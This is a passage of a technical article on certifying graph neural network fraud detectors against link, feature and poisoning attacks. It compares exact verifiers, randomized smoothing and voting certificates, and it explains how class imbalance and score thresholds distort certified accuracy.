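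GNNev also verifies only detectors built from the standard GraphSAGE layer in PyTorch Geometric, a common GNN library. The results for GraphSAGE do not carry over to CARE-GNN or PC-GNN, whose neighbour filters would need additional constraints. For detectors too large or complicated for exact methods, a tester can use randomized smoothing, whose guarantees hold with high probability.

### RobLight: many quick checks instead of one solver

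In October 2025, Lu and colleagues introduced RobLight, an exact verifier that does not use a general-purpose solver. They argue that a solver like Gurobi misses shortcuts because it has no access to the structure of the GNN behind the constraints. RobLight searches through the possible changes directly and uses two fast checks to shorten the search.

At the start, every fragile edge is undecided. RobLight then repeats these steps:

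1. Run the GNN on the graph with every undecided link in its original state. If the prediction has changed, report an attack.
2. Compute bounds on the scores over all the ways of settling the undecided links. If the prediction cannot change, abandon this branch of the search.
3. Otherwise, pick an undecided link and split the search in two. In one branch the link changes, which uses up one unit of the budget. In the other it stays as it was.

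If every branch ends without an attack, the prediction is robust. RobLight tries the branch with the change first, because it is more likely to contain an attack and leaves less budget to search. It also starts with links close to the target, which affect the prediction most. After each decision, it recalculates only the vectors that the link can influence and reuses the rest.

RobLight also computes narrower ranges by combining each neighbour's features before summing over neighbours. Suppose a neighbour has a suspicion score of 0.6 and a legitimacy score of 0.4, the attacker can delete its link, and the next layer subtracts the sum of legitimacy from the sum of suspicion. If RobLight computed the two sums first, the neighbour could add anything from 0 to 0.6 to suspicion and from 0 to 0.4 to legitimacy, so its effect on the difference would range from −0.4 to 0.6. RobLight instead subtracts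 first, so the neighbour contributes 0.2 if the link exists and 0 if it does not, which reduces the width of the range from 1.0 to 0.2. This also works for means but not for maximum aggregation, which was the slowest for RobLight in most of the tests.

Lu and colleagues compared RobLight with GNNev on four-layer GNNs, one layer more than earlier exact tools could handle reliably. The table gives the results on Cora. They ran each tool on every node at deletion budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10, with a limit of 300 seconds per task. The average times include only completed tasks.

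| Aggregation | Solved by RobLight, of 10,832 | Average time | Solved by GNNev | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10,826 | 0.22 s | 8,122 | 23.3 s |
| Maximum | 10,813 | 0.36 s | 7,092 | 93.6 s |
| Mean | 10,832 | 0.11 s | 7,473 | 24.0 s |

RobLight was more than ten times faster in every setting. The speedup was especially useful for vulnerable nodes, because RobLight's first check often finds an attack almost immediately. With GNNev, robust nodes are easier to verify than vulnerable ones.

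The extra speed allows RobLight to compute a node's exact robustness radius, the largest budget at which its prediction is still safe. The radius gives a tester more information than a pass or fail at one chosen budget. For the mean-aggregated GNN on Cora, 1,422 of 2,708 nodes kept their class however many links the attacker deleted. Another 1,284 could be broken, and 86% of these needed no more than three deletions. This matches what Liu and colleagues found with three-layer models.

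RobLight has not been run on a fraud graph. The five node-classification graphs it was tested on are all sparse, with about one to two incoming links per node. Yelp's R-U-R graph has a similar average of 2.1, so RobLight may be able to verify many of its reviews. Reviews by very active users would be harder to verify, because a user with 20 reviews produces 380 directed links. Amazon's much denser U-P-U graph would be harder throughout.

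The number of checks still grows exponentially with the number of fragile edges, though more slowly than in an exhaustive search. With sum aggregation on Cora and a budget of 10, it was roughly $2^{0.3(|F|+1)}$, where $|F|$ is the number of fragile edges that could affect the target. For 20 fragile edges, that is about 80 checks, compared with two million for an exhaustive search. For 100, it would be 1.3 billion, which would take almost two hours even at the 0.005 milliseconds per check that RobLight needed on Cora. Smaller budgets would reduce the work, but Lu and colleagues call the scale of exact verification extremely limited. They know of no tool that has handled more than four layers with 32 values per node.

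RobLight handles only link changes, so it could not have found the username attack. For feature changes, Lu and colleagues suggest using verifiers designed for ordinary neural networks, since the problem is much the same when the links stay fixed.

A second verifier can also help check the first. Lu and colleagues left one version of Hojny's tool out of their comparison because a bug could make it report that no attack existed when one did. A tester can confirm a reported attack by running the detector on the altered graph. A "robust" verdict is harder to test, but two verifiers should give the same result on every task that both complete, except for exact ties, which GNNev counts as attacks and RobLight does not. Testers can also run a strong attack on the supposedly robust nodes, with the same permitted changes. A single success would reveal an error in the verifier or its settings.

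## Certificates from random noise and from voting

Exact verifiers handle only certain GNNs and small neighbourhoods. Randomized smoothing and voting certificates apply more widely because their proofs don't need to analyse the GNN's calculations. Both run the detector on many altered versions of the graph, take a majority vote, and prove that a small attack cannot change enough votes to alter the result. Randomized smoothing alters the graph with random noise, while voting certificates divide its links into fixed groups. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not the original detector, so a platform has to use the vote in production.

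### Deleting links at random

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, developed a version of smoothing for sparse graphs. The method creates thousands of noisy copies of the graph, deleting each existing link with one probability and adding each missing link with another. The detector classifies the target node in each copy, and the most frequent class becomes the prediction.

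In the simplest case, the noise only deletes links. Let $q$ be the probability that it deletes any given link, and let $p$ be the probability that the detector classifies the node as fraud in a noisy copy of the original graph. Suppose the attacker inserts $r$ links:

1. The noise deletes all $r$ inserted links with probability $q^r$, because it treats each link independently.
2. When that happens, the result is an ordinary noisy copy of the original graph, which the detector classifies as fraud with probability $p$.
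3. In every other copy, at least one inserted link survives. The proof assumes the worst, which is that the detector classifies all these copies as benign.

The probability of a fraud vote after the attack is therefore at least $p \times q^r$. With two classes, fraud keeps its majority if

$$p \times q^r > 0.5$$

For $q = 0.9$ and $p = 0.6$, the left side is 0.54 with one inserted link and 0.486 with two, so the certificate covers only one.

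A similar argument works for an attacker who deletes $r$ links. A noisy copy of the original graph lacks all $r$ links with probability $q^r$, and such a copy is indistinguishable from a noisy copy of the attacked graph. Even if every benign vote came from these copies, the probability of a benign vote after the attack could not exceed $(1-p)/q^r$. Fraud keeps its majority if this is below 0.5. With $q = 0.9$, the two conditions give:

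| Smoothed probability of fraud, $p$ | Inserted links covered | Deleted links covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 6 | 37 |

The drawback is that the noise deletes nine links in ten, so a YelpChi review with two R-U-R neighbours loses both in 81% of the copies. Even a unanimous vote can certify against at most six inserted links at this noise level. Covering the 40 links that a single new review can create would require $q$ to exceed 0.982, which would leave fewer than one link in 50.

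The deletion column is relevant to fraud because, as Bojchevski and colleagues point out, the graph that a platform observes may already contain the attacker's links. Suppose the vote classifies a review as legitimate and the certificate covers eight deletions. Removing any eight or fewer links would leave the verdict unchanged, so if a fraudster added that many, those links did not change the verdict.

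### How many copies are enough

There are too many possible copies to compute $p$ exactly, so the tester runs the detector on a random sample and calculates a Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard lower confidence limit for a proportion. If all $n$ sampled copies give the same class, this bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk that the bound is too high. With $\alpha = 0.001$, 100 unanimous copies give a bound of 0.933, which covers five inserted links at $q = 0.9$. With 10,000 copies the bound rises to 0.9993, which covers six.

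The risk applies to each node separately. In a test set of 18,000 reviews, $\alpha = 0.001$ allows about 18 overestimated probabilities on average. The same noisy copies can be reused for every node because a GNN classifies the whole graph in one run.

### Adding random links as well

The limit of six disappears if the noise also adds links, because the noise could then have produced the same links as the attacker. Suppose the noise deletes existing links with probability 0.6 and adds missing ones with probability 0.2. If an attacker inserts 20 links, each noisy copy contains eight of them on average. Without the attack, the noise would add four of the same links on average. The distributions of noisy copies with and without the attack overlap enough that fraud keeps its majority if $p$ is at least about 0.98.

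To find such thresholds, Bojchevski and colleagues sort the possible copies by how many of the attacker's changes the noise reproduces. For $r$ changes, there are only $r + 1$ cases, however large the graph. They then assume that the detector's fraud votes fall in the cases that the attack makes less common.

Random links quickly outnumber real ones in a sparse graph. On the citation graph Cora-ML, adding 1% of the missing links gives each node about 28 random neighbours, compared with six real ones. On T-Finance, adding 20% of the missing links and deleting 20% of the real ones would leave an average account with about 7,700 random neighbours and roughly 430 real ones. Bojchevski and colleagues found that link additions were the hardest changes to certify, which is a problem for fraud detection, where adding links is usually easier than removing them.

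### Cleaning the noisy copies

To recover some of the lost accuracy, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AuditVotes*, clean each noisy copy before the GNN classifies it:

1. Before smoothing begins, a small model scores every pair of nodes by how likely they are to be linked, using only their features.
2. In each noisy copy, the method removes links with low scores and adds links between pairs with high scores. It sets the thresholds from the noise level, so that it removes more links when the noise has added more.
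3. The GNN classifies the cleaned copy and casts its vote.

The original proof still applies because the cleaning step and the GNN together count as one detector. However, the proof assumes that the attacker changes only links, so the certificate does not cover a fraudster who changes the scores by editing features. Storing a score for every pair of nodes also takes a lot of memory, with about 1.5 billion entries for T-Finance.

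On the citation graph CiteSeer, cleaning raised certified accuracy from 14.7% to 70.9% for an attacker who adds 20 links, with little change in running time. Certified accuracy is the share of all tested nodes that the vote classifies correctly and that have a certificate.

### An error in the confidence filter

AuditVotes can also discard the GNN's low-confidence votes. A small example contradicts Lai and colleagues' theorem that the certificate remains valid under any filter that depends only on the noisy copy, with $p$ measured among the remaining votes.

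Suppose the noise deletes 90% of links and adds none. Of every 1,000 noisy copies of the original graph, the GNN votes for fraud with low confidence on 950 and with high confidence on 50. The filter keeps only the 50 high-confidence votes, so $p = 1$ and the theorem certifies the prediction against up to six inserted links. If the fraudster inserts one link, it survives in about 100 copies, and the GNN confidently votes for benign on those. Of the other 900 copies, 45 still produce a confident vote for fraud, so the prediction changes to benign by 100 votes to 45.

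The theorem fails because an attack can change which votes pass the filter as well as how the GNN votes. A tester can fix this by including the discarded votes in the total. Fraud then starts with 5% of all votes instead of 100% of those that pass the filter. After the attacker inserts one link, the proof guarantees fraud only 4.5% of the votes and allows benign up to 10%, so the tester correctly issues no certificate. The filter's reported gains need to be recalculated this way, including the rise from 51.7% to 61.3% on CiteSeer when the attacker deletes 20 links.

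### Smoothing on financial graphs

Lai and colleagues also tested AuditVotes on T-Finance and on data from AMLSim, which simulates bank transfers with known laundering patterns. These tests used cleaning without the confidence filter, so the error above does not affect them. The table gives certified accuracy (%) by the number of links the attacker may add.

| Graph and method | 0 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
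|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Finance, smoothing alone | 36.8 | 23.9 | 20.1 | 15.5 |
| T-Finance, AuditVotes | 86.8 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| AMLSim, smoothing alone | 50.9 | 50.9 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| AMLSim, AuditVotes | 75.5 | 74.6 | 74.6 | 74.2 |

The result stays at 86.8% for every budget, but a model that ignores links would also produce a constant result. So would a model that gives every account the same label, which may explain the constant 50.9% on AMLSim. The tests included no features-only model, so they don't show whether the certified detector benefits from the links.

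The accuracy figures also combine illicit and benign accounts. At T-Finance's usual fraud rate of 4.6%, labelling every account benign would be 95.4% accurate, so 86.8% is a good result only if the test set was more balanced. The test may also have used only part of the graph, since smoothing alone ran out of memory on PubMed, a citation graph with half as many nodes as T-Finance.

### Dividing the graph into votes

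*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) replaces the random noise with a fixed division of the graph. A hash function, which converts an identifier into a number that looks random but never changes, assigns each link to one of $T$ groups. Every group contains all the nodes and their features, but only its own links. The same GNN classifies the target once in each group, and the class with the most votes is the final prediction.

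Adding or deleting a link affects only one group, so it changes at most one vote. If the leading class has $c_a$ votes and the runner-up has $c_b$, the prediction survives $m$ changed links whenever

$$m \le \left\lfloor \frac{c_a - c_b - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 22 of 30 groups vote for fraud and eight for benign. Seven changed votes would produce a tie at 15 each, so the certificate covers seven links if fraud wins ties and six if benign does. With 30 groups, no certificate can exceed 15.

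Counting links works poorly against new accounts or reviews because each one can add many links. AGNNCert therefore has a second version that treats each link as two one-way links and puts all of a node's outgoing links in the same group. A new node can then influence the target in only one group, however many links it has.

The difference is large for the gang attack MonTi, which added an average of 25 reviews and 2,120 links on YelpChi. Certifying a fraud prediction against that attack would require a lead of about 4,240 votes in the link version but only about 50 in the node version. For the three-review budget in the earlier threat-model form, 19 votes for fraud from 30 groups would be enough, as long as the new reviews do not change the target's features.

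That condition leaves a gap in the guarantee. The proof for AGNNCert limits only how a changed node affects other nodes, although Li and Wang describe the method as a defence against arbitrary changes to links, nodes and features. The target's own features appear in every group, so editing them could change every vote. The certificate would therefore not cover the username attack on Amazon. On Elliptic, the target's own features include statistics about its neighbours, so a new payment should change those features too, and could change every vote.

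Li and Wang tested AGNNCert on citation graphs and on graphs of Amazon products, which are unrelated to the Amazon fraud graph. AGNNCert lowered accuracy by up to six percentage points in the node-classification tests. On a graph of 2.4 million products with 80 groups, accuracy fell from 72% to 68%, and classification took 107 seconds instead of 1.1. AGNNCert is still much faster than smoothing. On Cora-ML, it certified the test nodes in about seven seconds, while an earlier smoothing method with 50,000 noisy copies took 1,658.

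Lai and colleagues compared deletion noise with a 20-group vote on Cora-ML. The vote used the same link-splitting rule as AGNNCert. The table gives certified accuracy (%) when the attacker deletes links.

| Method | 0 links | 7 links | 10 links | Largest number covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting with 20 groups | 68.3 | 65.1 | 5.7 | 10 |
| Smoothing | 78.1 | 59.6 | 54.9 | 30 |

Voting keeps nearly all its accuracy until it approaches its limit of half the groups, then its accuracy drops sharply. Smoothing loses accuracy sooner but covers larger attacks. More groups would raise the voting limit but leave fewer links in each group.

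### Certificates against poisoned training data

All the groups in AGNNCert share one trained GNN, so an attacker who poisons the training graph can change the model's weights and, as a result, every vote. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PGNNCert, which solves this by training a separate GNN on each group.

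In the link version, a poisoned link affects one of these GNNs. In the node version, it can affect two, because the link's two directions may belong to different groups. An injected node still affects only one. The rest of the proof works as before. Training has to be reproducible, with fixed random seeds, because otherwise a GNN could change between runs even when its group contains no poisoned data.

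Li and colleagues also attacked a 60-group version on Cora-ML with Metattack, an established poisoning attack. The certificate covered 25 changes, but even 40 lowered accuracy only from 67.5% to 66.1%. Metattack was not designed to target the voting scheme, however, so an attack that was might do more damage.

PGNNCert does not cover false labels, which fraudsters may also be able to create. Amazon's labels, for example, come from helpfulness votes, and a fraud ring could cast some of those votes itself. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents ST-GPA, which certifies predictions against poisoned labels and links together. The method divides the labels and links among the groups and trains a separate GNN on each group. A lead of 41 votes certifies a prediction against any mix of 20 label and link changes, such as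 15 false labels and five added links.

Dividing the labels leaves each GNN with very little to learn from. With 80 groups on Cora-ML, each has about ten labelled nodes for seven classes, and the ensemble's accuracy is only about 40%, compared with 79% for a single GNN trained on all the data. ST-GPA compensates by generating extra training data within each group:

1. It links nodes that an initial GNN confidently assigns to the same class.
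2. It spreads the known labels to nearby nodes along the links.
3. It trains another GNN and adds that model's most confident predictions as labels.

These steps never share data between groups, so a poisoned label or link still affects only one vote. In most label and link tests, they restored accuracy to 70–80%. Protecting against both kinds of poisoning at once was harder. On the smaller citation graphs, Gosch and colleagues could use only about ten groups and certified almost nothing, even against a single change. The larger PubMed graph supported 200 groups.

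They also compared ST-GPA with LabelCert, an exact certificate for label poisoning that applies only to infinitely wide networks and a few dozen labels. On a two-class version of Cora-ML with 5% of labels poisoned, certified accuracy was 66.5% for ST-GPA and 68.7% for LabelCert. With 10% poisoned, it was 36.2% for ST-GPA and 32.6% for LabelCert. LabelCert can be lower despite being exact because the two methods certify different models, which are not equally robust.

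ST-GPA relies on linked nodes having the same class. In experiments on synthetic graphs, it began to help when at least 60% of links joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well above 70%. On YelpChi, spreading labels along the links could mark much of the fraud as benign, because only 7% of a fraudulent review's neighbours are also fraudulent. YelpChi's overall share of same-class links still appears high enough for ST-GPA, since even random links would give a share of about 75%.

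### The features-only test

Gosch and colleagues consider a certificate against link poisoning useful only if its certified accuracy exceeds the ordinary accuracy of a features-only network. The node version of PGNNCert with 60 groups fell below that threshold on every dataset they tested. With more than 50 groups, a Cora-ML node has almost no links left in each group, so each GNN is effectively a weaker features-only network.

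The same test applies to AGNNCert and to smoothing. It is especially demanding on the Amazon fraud graph, where links barely improve detection.

### Comparison with exact verification

| | Exact verification | Randomized smoothing | Voting against evasion | Voting against poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Up to 200 nodes around each target in the fraud tests | Whole graphs, with thousands of detector runs | 2.4 million nodes | 19,717 nodes for links, 169,343 for labels |
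| Permitted detectors | A few standard GNN layers | Any detector | GNNs that pass messages only along links | One reproducibly trained GNN per group |
| Guarantee | Certain | Holds with a chosen probability | Certain | Certain |
| If there is no certificate | A successful attack exists, unless time ran out | An attack may or may not exist | An attack may or may not exist | An attack may or may not exist |
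| Lost accuracy | None | Severe if the noise adds many links and nothing removes them | Up to 6 points | Small with few groups, large if labels become scarce |
| Fraud graphs tested | Amazon and Yelp | T-Finance and AMLSim | None | None |

Of these methods, only exact verification can check a detector already in use without changing it. Smoothing and voting require a new detector, which the platform should compare with the old one at the same false-alarm rate before considering the certificates.

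Voting has not been tested on fraud detection, although some fraud graphs may suit it better than citation graphs do. With 30 groups, an average T-Finance account would still have about 36 neighbours in each. A YelpChi review with two R-U-R neighbours would have none in at least 28 of the groups, so the graph's most informative links would be missing from nearly every vote. T-Finance would therefore be a sensible first test for AGNNCert, with a features-only network as the baseline.

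## What class imbalance does to certified guarantees

A detector that labels every YelpChi review legitimate catches no fraud, yet its certified accuracy is 85.5% at every attack budget. Its output doesn't depend on the graph, so no attack can change it and every prediction is certified. Its accuracy equals the share of legitimate reviews in the dataset, which is 39,277 of 45,954 according to DGL, the software library that distributes the dataset.

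Certified accuracy hides this failure because it pools the two classes, as in the definition that Lai and colleagues use. Splitting it by class gives two more useful rates. Certified fraud recall is the share of all fraud nodes that the detector catches and that hold a certificate at a given budget. Certified clearance, its counterpart, is the share of all honest nodes that the detector clears and that hold a certificate. If $\pi$ is the base rate, then

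$$\text{certified accuracy} = \pi \times \text{certified fraud recall} + (1-\pi) \times \text{certified clearance}$$

At a base rate of 1%, raising certified fraud recall from 0% to 100% adds one percentage point to certified accuracy. Certified fraud recall is also easy to inflate, since a detector that flags everything scores 100% on it, but that detector's certified clearance is 0%. Evaluations should therefore report both certified fraud recall and certified clearance.

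### GNNev's models against an all-benign guess

The models that Liu and colleagues verified with GNNev show that accuracy is a poor measure of fraud detection. The researchers set aside 420 nodes per class on Amazon and 2,400 per class on Yelp for training and validation, and tested on the rest. They do not report the accuracy of labeling every node benign, but it can be calculated from the split. If the Amazon graph contains 821 fraud nodes and the Yelp graph contains 6,677, the test sets contain 401 and 4,277 respectively.

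| Test set | Sum | Maximum | Mean | All-benign guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, unlabelled users counted as benign | 95.97% | 96.19% | 97.55% | 96.4% |
| Amazon, unlabelled users left out | 95.97% | 96.19% | 97.55% | 94.9% |
| Yelp | 79.12% | 79.02% | 80.52% | 89.6% |

The Amazon comparison depends on whether the test set includes the 3,305 unlabelled users. DGL's random split leaves them out, but Liu and colleagues made their own split. They list all 11,944 users and put "the remaining nodes" in the test set. If those nodes include the unlabelled users, only the mean-aggregated model beats the guess; otherwise, all three models do. The published accuracies are possible with either test set.

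Accuracy also barely constrains fraud recall. With the unlabelled users included, the mean-aggregated Amazon model made about 272 errors, so its recall could be anywhere from 32%, if all of them were missed frauds, to 100%, if none were. On Yelp, the same calculation limits precision. Even if the mean-aggregated model caught every fraudulent review, only 35% of the reviews it flagged would have been fraudulent.

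The models can still be useful, because a detector that catches fraud will also raise some false alarms. GNNev's proofs are unaffected because they concern individual predictions.

### Noise and the shrinking fraud region

Rarity can also weaken the certificates themselves. In randomized smoothing, the majority vote over noisy copies can favour one class over another.

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko et al., 2021) proves that strong Gaussian noise shrinks a class's decision region, the set of inputs the classifier assigns to that class, if the region is bounded. Suppose a detector flags an account when one feature lies between −1 and 1, and smoothing adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to that feature. At $\sigma = 1.4$, only accounts in roughly the middle half of the range still get a majority of fraud votes. At $\sigma = 1.5$, even an account at the centre gets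 only 49.5% of the votes, so the smoothed detector flags no accounts.

Mohapatra and colleagues found large differences between classes on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. In models trained on noisy images, raising the noise level $\sigma$ from 0.12 to 1.00 reduced accuracy from 68% to 21% on the worst class and from 93% to 73% on the best. Over the same range, the average certified radius of correctly classified images tripled. In models trained without noise, $\sigma = 0.5$ reduced accuracy to zero on more than three quarters of the classes and left one class at 98%.

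The ten classes in CIFAR-10 are equally common, so rarity did not cause these differences. They depend on the shapes of the decision regions. Fraud is at risk if it forms small pockets surrounded by ordinary behaviour, but it does not do so in every dataset.

The majority vote carries over to graphs, but the proofs do not carry over directly, because smoothing a graph usually means adding and deleting links instead of shifting numbers. The rarity of fraud affects the vote. YelpChi has 5.9 honest reviews for every fraudulent one, so a classifier trained to make as few errors as possible flags a review only if the evidence is more than 5.9 times as likely to come from a fraudulent review as from an honest one.

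Suppose the evidence from a fraudulent review is 10 times as likely if the review is fraudulent as if it is honest. The probability of fraud is then 63%, and the detector flags the review. If noise reduces that factor to 5, the probability falls to 46% and the detector clears it. For an honest review with equally strong evidence of innocence, the same noise raises the probability of fraud from 1.7% to 3.3%, and the detector still clears it. Noise that weakens the evidence equally for both classes therefore makes the detector miss fraud but does not make it flag honest reviews.

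Link noise can remove nearly all the evidence in a neighbourhood. In YelpChi's R-U-R graph, adding 1% of the missing links gives each review about 460 random neighbours. A fraudulent review whose two real neighbours are both fraudulent then has a neighbourhood that is 14.9% fraudulent, compared with 14.5% for an honest review with two honest neighbours. Unless something removes the random links first, the GNN has to rely on the review's own features. Lai and colleagues' cleaning step removes such links, but their pooled results on financial graphs do not show whether it recovers fraudulent accounts as well as it recovers honest ones.

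One possible remedy is to use less noise near rare classes. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) showed that this helps in a two-dimensional example with one very narrow class, but that the noise level can change only slowly from one input to another. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, a certificate based on 99.9% of the votes cannot cover a neighbouring input whose noise level is more than about 5% lower. For YelpChi's 32 features, their formula allows a drop of up to 42%, so the noise level can vary more on fraud data. However, the method applies only to Gaussian noise on features, not to links.

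### Narrow majorities for fraud

The size of the majority matters just as much for voting certificates, which add no noise. Suppose 60 groups vote and a tie counts as a successful attack. A fraud prediction that wins by 34 votes to 26 survives three changed votes, because a fourth would make it 30 to 30. A benign prediction that wins by 58 to 2 survives 27.

Pooled certified accuracy counts these two predictions equally at a budget of three, but only the benign one at a budget of ten. If most fraud predictions have narrow margins and most benign ones have wide margins, the pooled figure barely falls as the budget grows, even though most fraud predictions lose their certificates.

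ST-GPA trains a separate GNN on each group's share of the labels, so fraud is likely to win votes only narrowly. A training set with 40% of Amazon's labelled users contains about 328 fraudulent ones. Dividing the set among 60 groups gives each group five or six fraudulent users and 52 benign ones. If the division is random, about five groups would have two or fewer fraudulent users, and a GNN trained on so few may vote benign for almost everyone.

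If a voting test records how many votes each class received, a tester can check for this by plotting the vote margins separately for fraudulent and benign nodes. The plot also shows how far the number of groups could rise before fraud loses its majority.

### Why adversarial training can hurt the rare class

Adversarial training is a common way to prepare a model for certification, but it does not itself provide a certificate. Cho, Lee and Kim (2025) proved in *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* that adversarial training can make the rare class less robust than ordinary training does.

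In their model, each example has $n$ independent features. Each feature has variance 1 and averages $\eta$ in the common class and $-\eta$ in the rare one. The common class is $r$ times as frequent, and the attacker can shift every feature by up to $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon < \eta$. For the best ordinary classifier and the best adversarially trained one, the error on the rare class under attack is

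$$R_{\text{ordinary}} = \Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{n}(\eta-\epsilon) + \frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt{n}\,\eta}\right), \qquad R_{\text{adversarial}} = \Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{n}(\eta-\epsilon) + \frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt{n}\,(\eta-\epsilon)}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formulas differ only in the last denominator, which is smaller for adversarial training. The error on the rare class is therefore higher whenever $r$ exceeds 1.

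The reason is the same as in the smoothing example. Adversarial training fits the classifier to features that the attacker has already pushed towards the other class, so they carry less evidence and the base rate matters more. The table applies the formulas to four features with $\eta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$ and reports all errors under attack.

| Fraud rate | Fraud missed, ordinary training | Fraud missed, adversarial training | Overall error, ordinary training | Overall error, adversarial training |
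|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 14.5% (YelpChi) | 28.9% | 45.5% | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 55.9% | 90.3% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Adversarial training lowers overall error in both imbalanced cases, as designed, but it does so by protecting the honest majority. At a fraud rate of 1%, its overall error is 0.95%, barely below the 1% from flagging nobody.

Experiments by Cho and colleagues support the same conclusion. On a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class had 50 times as many images as its smallest, a model trained with standard adversarial training classified 29.3% of test images correctly under attack, but only 1.0% of those in the rarest class. Their remedy trains a teacher model on a balanced sample, then trains the main model to imitate it. This raised accuracy under attack to 36.9% for the rarest class and 38.9% overall.

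The theorem assumes a linear classifier, independent features and training that counts every error equally, and it does not account for messages between neighbours. Weighting the classes equally sets $r$ to 1, which removes the extra penalty, so balanced sampling of the kind used for PC-GNN and GNNev's models should also help here. If a detector is adversarially trained on a graph with its natural fraud rate, a tester should compare recall on attacked fraud before and after that training, because an improvement in overall accuracy could come entirely from the honest class.

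Rebalancing can also make a model look more robust than it is. In *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021) rescaled a classifier's final weights to favour rare classes. Accuracy rose from 29.3% to 39.1% under a standard gradient attack but stayed at 28.2% under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. Rescaling changed the size of the model's scores, which made the gradients less useful to the weaker attack. Robustness tests of a fraud detector with class-weighted outputs therefore need an attack whose objective does not depend on the scale of the scores.

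### Reading a balanced sample

Suppose that in a balanced sample like GNNev's, certificates cover 40% of the caught fraud nodes and 90% of the correctly cleared honest ones. The pooled rate is 65%. With the same certificates, it rises to 82.7% when weighted by YelpChi's actual class counts and to 89.5% at a fraud rate of 1%.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give a general formula for this gap in *Taming the Long Tail*. With two classes, the gap equals $\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \pi\right)$ times the difference between the class rates. For YelpChi, this is 0.355 × 50, or 17.7 percentage points. They also point out that an attacker can deliberately target the rare class, however infrequent it is. The weighted rate describes a review picked at random, but the relevant rate for a fraudster deciding whether an attack is worthwhile is 40%.

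Even 40% is too high as a measure of protection, because the sample leaves out the fraud that the detector missed. If recall is 70%, then

$$\text{certified fraud recall} = 0.70 \times 0.40 = 28\%$$

The honest class needs the same correction. With 70% recall, the mean-aggregated Yelp model's accuracy of 80.5% would imply that it clears about 82% of honest reviews. If certificates cover 90% of those, the model clears 74% of honest reviews with a certificate. Weighting both classes by YelpChi's base rate gives a certified accuracy of 67%, well below the 85.5% a detector would get by labeling every review honest.

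*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (Xian, Yang and Yu, 2026) reports results for rare classes separately, along with a balanced score that averages the classes equally. For the certificates here, the balanced score is the average of 28% and 74%, or 51%. Any detector that gives every node the same label scores 50%, so the balanced score shows that this detector would add little.

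The number of fraud nodes limits how precise these estimates can be. Amazon's test set has about 400. If the detector catches 280 of them and 112 of those are certified, certified fraud recall is 28%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 24% to 33%. Another detector at 32% might not be any better. Comparing the two detectors node by node on the same nodes is a more sensitive test.

The interval assumes nodes are independent, which is doubtful for fraud rings. The YelpChi gangs in Choi and colleagues' attack tests averaged about five reviews. If all the reviews in a gang held or lost their certificates together, 400 reviews would carry about as much information as 80 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow from 4 to 10 percentage points. Resampling whole gangs or users instead of single reviews accounts for this dependence.

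A balanced sample is still the right choice when only a limited number of accounts can be verified. At a fraud rate of 1%, a random sample of 1,000 accounts would contain about ten fraudulent ones, and finding 400 would take a sample of about 40,000. The tester has to reweight the results to the actual fraud rate before using them to describe a whole platform.

Reweighting cannot correct for nodes that the sample excluded, such as the 82% of fraudulent Yelp reviews with no R-U-R neighbours. If recall were 70% among both sampled and excluded reviews, and certificates covered 40% of the caught fraud in the sample, the sample would establish a certified recall of only 5% across all fraudulent reviews. The excluded reviews that the detector caught also count as certified in a deletion test, but their status is unknown in a test that allows new links.

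### Rankings, thresholds and review queues

A certificate for a predicted class does not protect the node's score. Suppose a detector flags every review that scores above 0.5. The dataset's only two fraudulent reviews score 0.95 and 0.90, and eight honest reviews score between 0.60 and 0.70. Even if both fraud predictions are certified, an attack within the certified limits could lower their scores to just above 0.5, which would rank them below all eight honest reviews.

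An attack then lowers the two fraud scores to 0.55. Both reviews are still flagged, so the certificates hold and recall is unchanged. But the fraudulent reviews now rank ninth and tenth instead of first and second, and PR-AUC falls from 1 to 0.16. Moderators who can check only the two top-ranked reviews would find both frauds before the attack and neither afterwards.

The attacker can also leave the fraudulent review unchanged and push it down the queue by raising the scores of other reviews or adding new ones that score higher. As in the Nash-Detect study, the attacker can do this by posting hundreds of obvious fakes from disposable accounts. To guarantee that the review ranks among the first $k$, a certificate would need a lower bound on its score and upper bounds on the scores of competing reviews, including new ones. A similar calculation gives a guaranteed minimum PR-AUC by assigning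 every fraud node its lowest possible score and every honest node its highest. This minimum is usually pessimistic because one attack budget rarely allows all those changes at once.

Changing the threshold also invalidates certificates, and rarity makes a change likely. At a fraud rate of 1%, a detector that catches 70% of fraud and clears 82% of honest accounts raises about 27 alerts for each fraud it catches. A bank would probably raise the threshold to cut that number. For a two-class GNN, flagging nodes whose estimated fraud probability exceeds $\tau$ means requiring

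$$s^{\text{fraud}} - s^{\text{benign}} > \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$$

GNNev requires a margin of zero, which corresponds to $\tau = 0.5$. But a model trained on equal numbers of each class gives probabilities as if half of all reviews were fake. Correcting for YelpChi's base rate raises the required margin to 1.77, and correcting for a 1% base rate raises it to 4.60. Suppose an attack can lower a fraud node's margin from 3 to 1 but no further. The node is certified when the required margin is zero, but the attack succeeds when it is 1.77.

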